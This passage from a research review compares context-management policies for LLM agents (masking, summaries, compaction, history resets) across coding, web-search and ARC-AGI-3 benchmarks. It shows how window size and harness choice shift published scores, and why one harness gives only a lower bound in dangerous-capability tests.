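The summarisers so far were ordinary models with a prompt. Yang, Shi and Zhao also trained Qwen3.5-9B separately under each policy, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. For summaries they used SUPO, which trains an agent's tool use and summary-writing together. The table compares summaries with masking before and after training, and includes a version that saves the whole history to a text file the agent can search.

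| Test | Masking, before | Summaries, before | Masking, after | Summaries, after | Summaries and searchable history, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three research questions | 18.6% | 45.2% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Questions about a recorded agent run | 42.1% | 41.7% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Exact values from a long list | 13.3% | 10.9% | 20.7% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| Entries in a long service log | 5.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 95.3% |

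After training, summaries had almost no advantage over masking on the three-question test, because masking improved and summaries got worse. The training material may have contributed to the decline in summaries, since 70% of it was single questions, which don't require an agent to hold several answers at once. Yang, Shi and Zhao trained one model once under each policy, and their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs. The result is a reason to doubt that training automatically favours summaries, but it doesn't support much beyond that.

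*ACON* (2025) optimises the summariser's written instructions. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks with its full history. A language model then compares the full and compressed histories and writes feedback, which another call uses to produce new versions of the instructions. The weights of the agent and the summariser stay fixed, so a developer with only API access to a model can use this method, but not SUPO.

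Two other methods also extend runs by compressing them. ReSum continues from a summary when the context window fills up, and Context Folding compresses parts of a run. Yang, Shi and Zhao discuss both but didn't test them, so their comparison with masking covers only SUPO.

### What summaries leave out

The last two rows of the table come from ContextBench, which measures the loss of detail directly. The agent receives 33,000 to 968,000 tokens of records in pieces, and only afterwards sees 24 questions about them. Summaries and masking both failed on this test. With the searchable history, the same model answered almost every question, so the failures were mainly due to missing text.

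ContextBench is an extreme case, because no summary that fits a 32,768-token window could hold hundreds of thousands of tokens of arbitrary values. The questions about recorded agent runs are closer to ordinary work. Many of them concern causes and changes of state, and on those questions the trained versions of all three methods scored within 1.2 points of each other. Summaries seem to preserve the course of events fairly well but lose exact values.

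A searchable history is a remedy that adds few tokens in some tasks. It took 6% more tokens than summaries alone on the three-question test, but 2.3 times as many on the recorded agent runs, for a gain of 0.9 points. Even the untrained model found 93.9% of the exact values with the search tool. Fan and colleagues' models, by contrast, often ignored a recall tool that fetched old observations by number. This may be partly because searching for a remembered name or key is easier than guessing which numbered event contains it.

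Measurements are harder to find for the details whose loss matters most in coding, such as a user's constraints, file paths and failed attempts. Lindenbauer and colleagues measured solve rates, costs and run lengths, but not how often a summary dropped each of these details. Their prompt covers user requirements, file paths, failing tests and code changes, but it has no heading for fixes that the agent tried and abandoned, which could be one reason for the longer runs.

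Xiao and colleagues tested LLMLingua-2, a small model that shortens text by deleting individual tokens. It reduced the names of test functions to fragments that nobody could match to the code. The agent solved 61 of the 100 tasks with LLMLingua-2, compared with 65 when the harness didn't shorten the steps.

A summary can also mislead the model by keeping a request the agent has already handled. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces a notice that a system called Hermes puts before every summary. The notice instructs the model to treat the summary as background, to leave the requests in it alone because they are finished, and to follow the latest user message if the two conflict. Masking keeps the messages in their original order, so the model can still identify which request came last.

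## How does the effect depend on the size of the context window?

A context policy has no effect until a run is long enough to trigger it. Most runs may trigger it with a small window and almost none with a large one, so results at one window size are a poor guide to results at another. Two groups have run the same tasks at several window sizes.

### Four models at four window sizes

Fan and colleagues tested their four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. At each size they compared four policies (masking, masking with a recall tool, summarisation, and the staged policy) with no policy. The table shows how many percentage points the four policies added, on average, to each model's solve rate on SWE-bench.

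| Model | 32k | 64k | 96k | 128k |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +12.2 | +4.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | +30.4 | +9.5 | +5.0 | +4.2 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | +48.4 | +35.0 | +15.5 | +6.3 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | +51.8 | +15.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Average | +35.7 | +15.9 | +5.5 | +2.7 |

On Terminal-Bench, the average gain fell from 9.5 points to 7.5, then 4.8, then 2.8. Most of the individual differences on this benchmark could be due to chance, because there were so few tasks and each was run once per setting.

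The average gain at 128,000 tokens was 2.7 points, but it varied widely between models. Two gained almost nothing, while Nemotron-3 550B gained about six points, a statistically significant gain under each of the four policies. It also had the longest runs, with a median of 70 to 74 turns. A window that is large enough for one model can therefore still limit another on the same tasks.

With no policy and a 32,000-token window, the largest Nemotron solved 6.4% of the tasks and the smallest solved 9.4%. With any of the policies, the largest solved at least 51.4% and the smallest at most 23.8%. An evaluator who tested both models in that window without a policy would have wrongly ranked the smallest above the largest.

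The solve rate depended much less on the size of the context window when there was a policy. As the window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average solve rate with a policy rose from 45.6% to 50.8%, while the rate without one rose from 10.0% to 48.1%.

The choice among the four policies mattered far less. Averaged over the models, their solve rates on SWE-bench were within 1.8 points of each other at every window size. The widest gap for a single model was seven points, with Nemotron-3 550B solving 58.4% with summaries and 51.4% with masking at 32,000 tokens. The 120B model did better with masking at the same window size, so the gap doesn't show that summaries are generally better.

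The recall tool made no visible difference to success. In 32 matched comparisons, masking with recall beat plain masking 15 times, lost 14 times and tied three times. Models seldom used the tool. The smallest Nemotron used it most, making 4.3 recall calls per task on Terminal-Bench at 32,000 tokens, where it scored 3.4 points lower than with plain masking.

### A policy mostly keeps runs going

The gain from managing context shrank as the window grew, and so did the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed. On SWE-bench, 78.7% of them overflowed at 32,000 tokens but only 8.7% at 128,000. The corresponding shares on Terminal-Bench were 61.0% and 12.1%. No run with a context-management policy overflowed at any window size.

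A rough calculation shows how much of the gain this can explain. Suppose a policy changes the outcome only of runs that would have overflowed, and all of those would otherwise have failed. Then

gain = overflow rate × success rate of the rescued runs

At 32,000 tokens, the rescued runs would need a success rate of 35.7/78.7, or about 45%, which is almost exactly the solve rate of all runs with a policy. At 128,000 tokens, they would need 2.7/8.7, or about 31%. A lower rate is plausible there because a run that outgrows such a large window is probably working on a harder task. The results are therefore consistent with the policy letting the agent finish and doing little else, although small benefits and harms could also cancel out.

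The trajectories support this account. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn by its purpose, such as finding the code, fixing it or testing the fix. Three people labelled a sample of the turns and agreed with GPT-5.5 about 94% of the time. With a 32,000-token window and no policy, the median SWE-bench run lasted 20 to 30 turns, depending on the model, and few runs got as far as testing a fix. With a policy, the median was roughly 50 to 180 turns, and agents went through the same phases in the same order. At 128,000 tokens, runs were nearly the same length with and without a policy.

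Policies that keep a run going also raise its cost. For Nemotron-3 550B at 32,000 tokens, the average cost per task was $0.26 with no policy, $1.25 with summaries and $2.57 with masking. Dividing by the solve rate gives about $4.06, $2.14 and $5.00 per solved task, so the runs with no policy were cheap mainly because they stopped early. Masking cost more than summarising because the masked history stayed close to the full window for much of the run. The paper lists no separate price for cached input, and a cache discount could change these ratios.

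### When a policy never runs

A compaction policy can have little effect on the overall score when the window is large, because compaction rarely runs. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, compaction ran in 87% of attempts with a compaction window of 16,384 tokens, 51% with 32,768 and 4% with 65,536. With the largest window, the overall score could change by at most four percentage points, even if compaction changed the outcome of every attempt in which it ran.

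The token count that triggers compaction also has to be far enough below the window's limit. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested this with a 27-billion-parameter model and a window of 56,320 tokens, attempting each of 25 tasks that had produced long runs twice. With the trigger at 24,000 tokens, compaction ran in 20 of 50 sessions, and in the matched pairs of long runs it did better in seven and worse in two. With the trigger at 48,000, it ran in only four sessions. Most of the others ended when a single stretch of reasoning used up the rest of the window before the conversation had reached the trigger. In the same experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, compaction ran once in 200 sessions, because that model usually stopped well before its history got too long.

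A wrong setting can produce the same result. In *FrogNano*'s software, the compaction trigger is a fraction of the compaction window, and a separate setting fixes the hard limit on context. With a window of 65,536 tokens and a trigger of 80%, compaction starts at about 52,400 tokens. If the hard limit is 32,768, every long run fails before reaching that point. The software doesn't check for this mistake, which silently disabled compaction in some of the paper's own experiments.

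### Three windows in a second harness

Lewis tested windows smaller than those of Fan and colleagues, and one much larger. The main experiment ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 480 seconds per attempt. The control harness had no policy and stopped when the context window overflowed, while the treatment used the graded shortening described earlier.

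| Window (tokens) | Solved, control | Solved, treatment | Difference in solve rate (95% interval) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | +17.2 points (+10.7 to +23.7) |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | +6.5 points (+0.6 to +13.0) |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | −0.6 points (−5.9 to +4.7) |

The middle result is borderline. Its interval excludes zero, but an exact test gives *p* = 0.06, based on 20 tasks solved only under treatment and nine solved only under control.

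The pattern was similar on 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. With a window of 49,152 tokens, the model solved 31 tasks under control and 72 under treatment. With 262,144 tokens, it solved 101 under control and 99 under treatment. Three other open models also solved more of the 169 Verified tasks with the treatment at 20,480 tokens. Devstral's total rose from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8's from 32 to 54 and Nemotron's from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

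Lewis also examined how much an agent could read before it filled the context window. Lewis used an earlier run with a large window to measure each task's required reading, the number of tokens needed before the first edit to the source code. On the Verified tasks, when the required reading was about 71% of the 20,480-token window, half the control runs filled the window before making any edit. The treatment raised that threshold by a factor of about two and a half. These results agree with Fan and colleagues' finding that unmanaged runs mostly ended while the agent was still looking for the code.

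The experiment can't isolate the effect of shortening the history, because the treatment also detected stalled work and corrected certain commands. At 20,480 tokens, the harness shortened results in 140 of the 169 runs, rewrote commands in 117 and responded to stalled work in 31. At 262,144 tokens, the same package produced no gain, although the stall detector and command rules were still active and there was little to shorten. That suggests the extra features don't help much by themselves, but they may matter more in a small window, since one of them stops oversized setup output from filling the context.

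At the smallest window, the treatment runs also did about twice as much work, using 6,517 turns and 80.7 million input tokens, compared with 3,280 turns and 37.8 million tokens in the control runs. The comparison therefore shows what an agent gains by continuing, but not whether a shortened history helps it do more with the same amount of work. Lewis ran each task only once per arm, so the run-to-run variation is unknown. Lewis started with 187 tasks and excluded the 18 that lacked a complete result in both arms within the time limit, leaving 169.

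At 20,480 tokens, the treatment solved 29 more tasks than the control. The control with the largest window solved 59 more than the control at 20,480, so the policy recovered about half of the loss from the smaller window. In Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench results, a policy at 32,000 tokens recovered about 94% of the difference between unmanaged runs at 32,000 and 128,000. These two percentages don't support a general rule because the windows, models and policies all differed, and Lewis also set a time limit and tested the three window sizes one after another as the harness changed.

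### How small can a managed window be?

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, tested budgets down to 8,000 tokens with a policy of their own. When the history reaches the budget, their harness:

1. keeps the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns whole;
2. drops every older tool result longer than 500 characters;
3. reduces each older tool call to the tool's name and main arguments, and cuts the model's older reasoning to 300 characters;
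4. throws away whatever remained from the previous compaction.

The last step means the harness never shortens the same text twice. The table gives solve rates for the two models with the most complete results.

| Benchmark and model | Full window | 32k | 16k | 8k |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GLM 5.1 | 71.4% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 65.1% |
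| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 | 59.2% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM 5.1 | 49.8% | 53.2% | 54.3% | 44.9% |

Even with a 16,000-token window, these models lost at most about two points, but with 8,000 tokens they lost between five and nine. The higher Terminal-Bench scores at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens might mean that old text had been distracting the models, but several of these gains are no larger than the spread that Nguyen and colleagues report for repeated runs.

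The choice of policy seems to matter more when the window is very small. Using summaries, Kimi K2.6 solved 55.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with a 16,000-token window and 43.0% with an 8,000-token window. The summarising agent cost $0.60 per task at 8,000 tokens, compared with $0.40 with the full window. Nguyen and colleagues designed one of the two methods compared, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

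### Does a larger window remove the problem?

A window large enough for the whole run prevents overflow, but the model still has to use a long history well. The experiments above with the largest windows provide little evidence of how well models do this. In Lewis's tests at 262,144 tokens, for example, fewer than 1% of tasks filled the window.

*AutoCompact* (2026) reports a gain from compaction even when the context window didn't overflow. It trained a coding agent to compact its own history at suitable points in the task, and compared it with an untrained agent in a setting where no run was long enough to force compaction. The trained agent did better, which the paper takes as a sign that keeping the complete history isn't always best. The paper acknowledges that training may also have improved the agent in other ways, but concludes that compaction accounts for some of the gain.

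*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) varies the amount of text an agent has to deal with. It adapts 15 office and data tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. The instructions stay the same while the data the agent would need to read increases from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 test cases at each size.

| Model | Window (tokens) | 8k of data | 64k | 128k | 256k |
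|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Some of this decline occurred because the harness kept only the most recent text when a history exceeded the model's window. This truncation probably explains part of Claude's low score at 256,000 tokens, but it is unlikely to explain Gemini's decline, because Gemini's window was about four times as large as the data.

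But more data also makes the task harder, because an agent with 30 courses to check has to find and combine more facts than one with three, even if it can recall everything it reads. Zeng and colleagues also found that most models stopped making more tool calls once the data passed 96,000 tokens, so some agents failed because they never read what they needed. The decline in the table therefore combines the effects of a harder task, incomplete reading and poorer use of long inputs, which the experiment can't separate.

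Models differ widely in how well they handle long inputs. On *AgentLongBench* (2026), which tests models on long records of agent activity, Grok-4.1 scored above 50 on inputs of up to 2 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens and scored below 40 and 30, respectively, at 1 million. Models usually did worse with an external memory system than when given the record directly.

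*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, February 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from weaker evidence. In its first experiment, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-32B ran as agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and solved 31%, 30.3% and 15.2% of them, respectively. The conversations generally stayed under 20,000 tokens. DeepSeek's successful runs averaged 8,538 tokens and its failed runs 15,554. That doesn't show that length caused the failures, since an agent that can't find a bug will usually keep looking.

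Raju and colleagues then gave models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that needed changing, and asked for a complete patch in a single reply. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano solved none. They attribute these results to the limits of long-context reasoning, but the models also lost the ability to run tests and correct mistakes. Some patches failed because their line numbers were wrong, an error an agent could have noticed and fixed. A fair test of length would have asked for the same single reply with a much shorter input, but the paper reports no such comparison. Only GPT-5-nano was tested in both halves of the study, and it is a small model, so its score of zero is weak evidence about the strongest models.

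*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text. Nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, carried out sequences of 2 to 32 simple operations, such as updating account balances. Success fell as the sequences grew. It fell at about the same rate when all the operations came in one prompt, and faster when the harness shortened the history.

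These histories were short, and each operation depended on earlier results, so the experiment mainly shows the danger of deleting text that the model still needs. Its argument about steps is still relevant to large windows. If each step succeeds with probability *r* and one mistake ruins the task, an agent completes *H* steps with probability *r*^*H*. With *r* = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps. A larger window gives an agent room for more steps without making any of them more reliable. (Mittal's forecasts for real benchmarks don't follow from this formula. The paper gives 42% for eight steps at a reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.)

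### Runs that outgrow any window

The largest context windows in common use hold about 1 million tokens. The hypothetical agent from the earlier section adds 2,000 tokens per turn, so it would fill a window that size after 498 turns, which takes less than three hours at 20 seconds per turn. If the harness masked all but the last ten observations, the run could last about 1,890 turns, or ten and a half hours. After that, the harness would also have to shorten the model's own reasoning and actions, or start a new conversation.

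A run can use millions of tokens in total without outgrowing its context window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, another set of software tasks, or about 52,000 tokens per turn. If the total counts the history again each time the harness sends it, and the history grows steadily, the history would reach around 104,000 tokens by the end, which fits in many current windows.

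Nguyen and colleagues give the clearest example of runs that don't fit in the context window. They asked agents to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor, on 50 problems from the KernelBench benchmark. The agents had 200 steps to improve their code. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled its 256,000-token window before reaching that limit, at a median of 99 steps, and its kernels ran on average 1.30 times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. With compaction at 128,000 tokens, the average was 2.23 after 200 steps and 3.58 after 400.

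As in the other experiments, the agent with a compaction policy did better partly because it could keep working. Here, though, the paper also compares the two agents at equal total cost, and compaction still led 2.02 to 1.30. Smaller prompts made each step cheaper, so the agent could make more attempts for the same money.

Over 400 steps, the policies differed more in cost than they had on ordinary coding tasks. Keeping only the most recent turns cost $21.52 per problem and gave a speedup of 2.86. Summaries cost $8.10 per problem and gave a speedup of 3.47, while Nguyen and colleagues' own method cost $8.32 and gave 3.58.

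## How far do published scores move with the context policy?

Most of the experiments so far used deliberately small windows. The context policy also affects the published scores of leading models, by roughly 10 to 20 points on a web-browsing benchmark and by more than 35 points on a set of puzzle games.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning. The agent gets no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by acting and watching what changes. The score compares the agent's efficiency with human players', so an agent that must rediscover a rule loses points even if it finishes the level.

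ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses:

- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model decides what to write in its visible notes, and the harness carries those notes forward through the game.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

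The widely quoted scores, 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter, come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The table compares the harnesses at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
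| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The choice of harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

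In the coding experiments with small windows, a context policy raised scores largely by letting the agent do more work, whereas Astra did better with less work. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

### How much of the gap comes from lost text?

OpenAI had looked into the same problem about five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways the official harness removed information at the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of past moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

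Suppose each move adds 4,000 characters (an invented figure), mostly a text picture of the game board. The harness would keep about 43 moves. At move 200, the model couldn't see the first 157 moves, and for the last 43 it would see its actions but not its reasoning. If it had learned at move 20 what a certain switch does, it would have to test the switch again unless a later note mentioned it.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained and replaced the character limit with compaction. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

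Neither comparison shows how much of the gain came from undoing truncation. OpenAI changed both settings and gives no score for either alone. It reports that retaining the reasoning made the model think for less time before each action and follow more coherent strategies, so retention probably accounts for a good part of the gain. ARC Prize's two harnesses also differ in both respects. ARC Prize's September description of the Standard harness mentions the notes but no character limit, so the July rule may not have applied to Astra.

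With no reasoning, Astra's scores still differed by 61.5 points between the harnesses. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had little of it to preserve, so either keeping more of the history helps a great deal by itself or the harnesses differ in some other way that matters. This evidence is weak because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, and in the Standard harness Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with low effort.

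A mismatch with training is another possible cause. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and with summaries of long conversations. The official harness therefore ran GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions unlike those in its training, which could have hurt its play even where the missing text would not have helped.

### Web browsing with and without context management

BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. An agent may need to run dozens of searches and read many pages, so its history grows quickly. Several developers publish two BrowseComp scores for the same model, one with a context policy and one without.

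*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its open model, gives a score of 51.4% with a 128,000-token window and no context policy. More than about 20% of the questions needed more tokens than that window allowed. DeepSeek tried several policies that took effect when the history reached 80% of the window. The score rose to 60.2% with summaries and to 67.6% with Discard-all, which deletes all earlier tool calls and their results and lets the model start again from the question.

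*GLM-5* (2026) reports that Zhipu's model scored 55.3% on BrowseComp with no context policy and 62.0% when the harness masked all but the last five observations. Adding a full reset whenever the history passed 32,000 tokens raised the score to 75.9%. Zhipu chose this threshold by trying different values. If it tried them on BrowseComp questions, the 75.9% partly reflects fitting the harness to the test.

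*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), on an agent for medical research, reports a gain of 10.6 points from Discard-all. The developers ran all these tests themselves. In an outside comparison, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. They allowed at most 100 turns and repeated each test five times.

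| Model | Policy | Score without | Score with | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Discard-all at 80% of the window | 51.4% | 67.6% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| GLM-5 | Last 5 observations kept, reset at 32,000 tokens | 55.3% | 75.9% | *GLM-5* |
| QuarkMedSearch | Discard-all at a preset length | 47.0% | 57.6% | *QuarkMedSearch* |
| GLM-4.7 | Summaries at 32,000 tokens | 33.8% | 49.0% | Xia and colleagues |
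| Qwen3.5-397B | Subtasks given to sub-agents | 35.0% | 54.0% | Xia and colleagues |

Outside tests confirm that the gains are large. Xia and colleagues' highest score with context management is only 54.0%, compared with 57.6% to 75.9% in the developers' tests, but they tested different models, and their limit of 100 turns may have kept some runs from reaching an answer. The graders also differ, and Zhipu found that BrowseComp scores depend on which model grades the answers and how its instructions are worded.

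The same policy may help less on other questions. *LoHoSearch* (2026) introduces a harder search benchmark. Adding resets and a check of the answer before submission raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on it by 6.8 points, compared with 14.0 on BrowseComp. The model solved roughly two-thirds more questions because it started from only about 10%, though the paper calls the gain marginal.

DeepSeek-V3.2's coding score barely depended on the harness. It stayed between 72% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified in several harnesses, including Claude Code, and with thinking turned off.

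### Why starting again helps

In the coding experiments with small windows, a context policy helped mainly by letting runs continue when they would otherwise have overflowed. That doesn't quite explain DeepSeek-V3.2's gain of 16.2 points. If 20% of its runs overflowed and the policy affected only those runs, 81% of them would have had to succeed after the reset. Even if 24% overflowed, those runs would have had to succeed as often as the average run, although questions that need so much searching are presumably harder than average.

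Xia and colleagues' data suggest another cause. Without a context policy, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had marked as uncertain in its reasoning, usually long before it had filled its 256,000-token window. No run ended for lack of space or turns. The model gave up or offered these uncertain wrong answers more often as failed searches accumulated in the history. Telling it to keep searching reduced the share of such endings only to 53.0%.

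The policies removed the record of earlier failures, and the model kept searching. With sub-agents, which work on part of the question and return only a summary, Qwen3.5 made 57.4 tool calls per question instead of 21.7. The share of runs in which it gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer fell to 6.4%. But 30.4% of runs reached a limit without an answer, so a higher turn limit might have raised the score further.

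*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) likens Discard-all to letting the model retry a question until an answer passes its own checks. On 200 BrowseComp questions, the model scored 66.0% in 302 steps with Discard-all and 57.0% in 131 steps with summaries. Part of the score difference therefore reflects the extra steps.

Repeated attempts can produce a similar gain without a context policy. Xia and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 eight times on each question, discarded the runs that ended in doubt and took the most common answer from the rest. This scored 62.3%, well above the best single-run policy, but took 174 tool calls per question, or about 22 per run. At equal numbers of tool calls, the best context policy scored higher on BrowseComp. DeepSeek also found that parallel runs could match Discard-all only by using many more steps, and concluded that benchmark comparisons have to count computation.

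The ranking of the policies differs between studies. Discard-all beat summaries in DeepSeek's tests, but *Lost in the Maze* (2025) found summaries substantially better on BrowseComp with GLM-4.7 Flash when the harness shortened the history every 50 turns. Xia and colleagues also got slightly higher BrowseComp scores with length-triggered summaries than with discarding. Their 100-turn limit may have contributed, since an agent that starts again uses up turns finding the same pages. By contrast, Step 3.5 Flash's published score of 69.0% comes from runs of up to 1,000 steps.

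The effect of a context policy also depends on the model. In *ClueFlow* (2026), Discard-all raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model on BrowseComp-Plus from 28.6% to 41.8%, while keeping the last five observations gave 29.6%. With the larger GLM-5.1 on BrowseComp, a combination of the two policies did better than Discard-all.

### Scores from different policies in one table

A context policy can change which model appears better. In DeepSeek's main results table, GPT-5 scores 54.9% on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores lower than GPT-5 without context management and 12.7 points higher with it. DeepSeek marks the managed scores with an asterisk and prints its own unmanaged score beside them.

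Newer reports often give only the score with context management. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Beam at 76.8% beside Kimi K3 at 91.2%, with a note that BrowseComp uses context management. Beam's harness resets the history and prompts the model to answer before its turns run out. *Jais 3* (2026) resets the history at 95,000 tokens and states that its BrowseComp scores are "not strictly comparable" because the harness differs between models. Other developers reset at 32,000, 72,000 or about 102,000 tokens. Since context policies move scores by 10 to 20 points, a five-point gap between two developers' managed scores is weak evidence of which model searches better.

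The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, where news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site made this mistake too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similarly mismatched comparison between OpenAI's July result of 38.3% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the public games and OpenAI's own harness, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on a separate, private set of games.

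ARC Prize now promises to report scores from both harnesses separately and label each one. But *Results*, its list of scores by model, still had a single ARC-AGI-3 column in November 2026, with no harness named. The column showed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

### Which score belongs to the model?

ARC Prize favors a common harness because it makes models comparable. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and each model must select what information to retain. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general AI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

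A harness can also contain the solution to a task. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score measured the builders' understanding of the game as much as the model's. For this reason, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, excludes such harnesses from the official leaderboard and puts them on a separate one.

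OpenAI objects that its two settings are general features of its API, used by default in ChatGPT and Codex, and contain no knowledge of the games. It argues that a test without them measures a version of the model that few customers use. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any API customer can turn on. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers that acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

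Chollet's distinction answers the worry about hand-built solutions, but a harness can still suit one model better than another. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial exams, provides a rare comparison of many models in the same harnesses. It tested 12 models in two common harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, and also tested ten of them in their developers' own harnesses. The table shows average scores over three runs for five of the models.

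| Model | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.1 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 43.9 |

Only four of the ten models scored best in their developer's own harness. Kimi K2.6 lost about 30 points in Kimi Code, where the newer Kimi K3 had its best result. This may be because the developer has since adapted Kimi Code to its newer models. The choice between common harnesses can also change how models rank. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 1.5 points higher than Kimi K3 in Terminus-2 and 13.1 points lower in mini-SWE-agent.

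These harnesses differ in their tools and instructions as well as their context policies, so the results don't isolate the effect of the policy. They do show that a common harness isn't necessarily neutral and that a model doesn't always perform best in its developer's harness. Finding out what a model can do therefore requires testing it in more than one harness.

### What a low score shows about a dangerous capability

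Developers and governments test whether models can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. The important claim is often negative: the model can't do this, so it needs no special safeguards. A claim of that kind covers every harness that a capable attacker could reasonably build or buy. If *s*(*h*) is the model's success rate in harness *h*, the claim concerns

max *s*(*h*) over all those harnesses,

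and a test in one harness gives only a lower bound on it. The low score supports the claim only to the extent that a better harness would not raise it much.

If a model solves none of 20 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% (a 95% upper limit), assuming that the tasks are a random sample and all the runs ended normally. If 12 of the runs instead ended because the history overflowed, only the other eight failures count as evidence, and the upper limit rises to 31%. The test also provides almost no evidence about longer tasks, because the short runs were the ones that finished.

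Counting overflows isn't enough to show how a context policy affects scores, though. Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs never overflowed, but a context policy raised its score by 19 points. ARC-AGI-3's July harness dropped old messages and let the model keep playing instead of stopping with an error, so the runs looked like those of a weak player.

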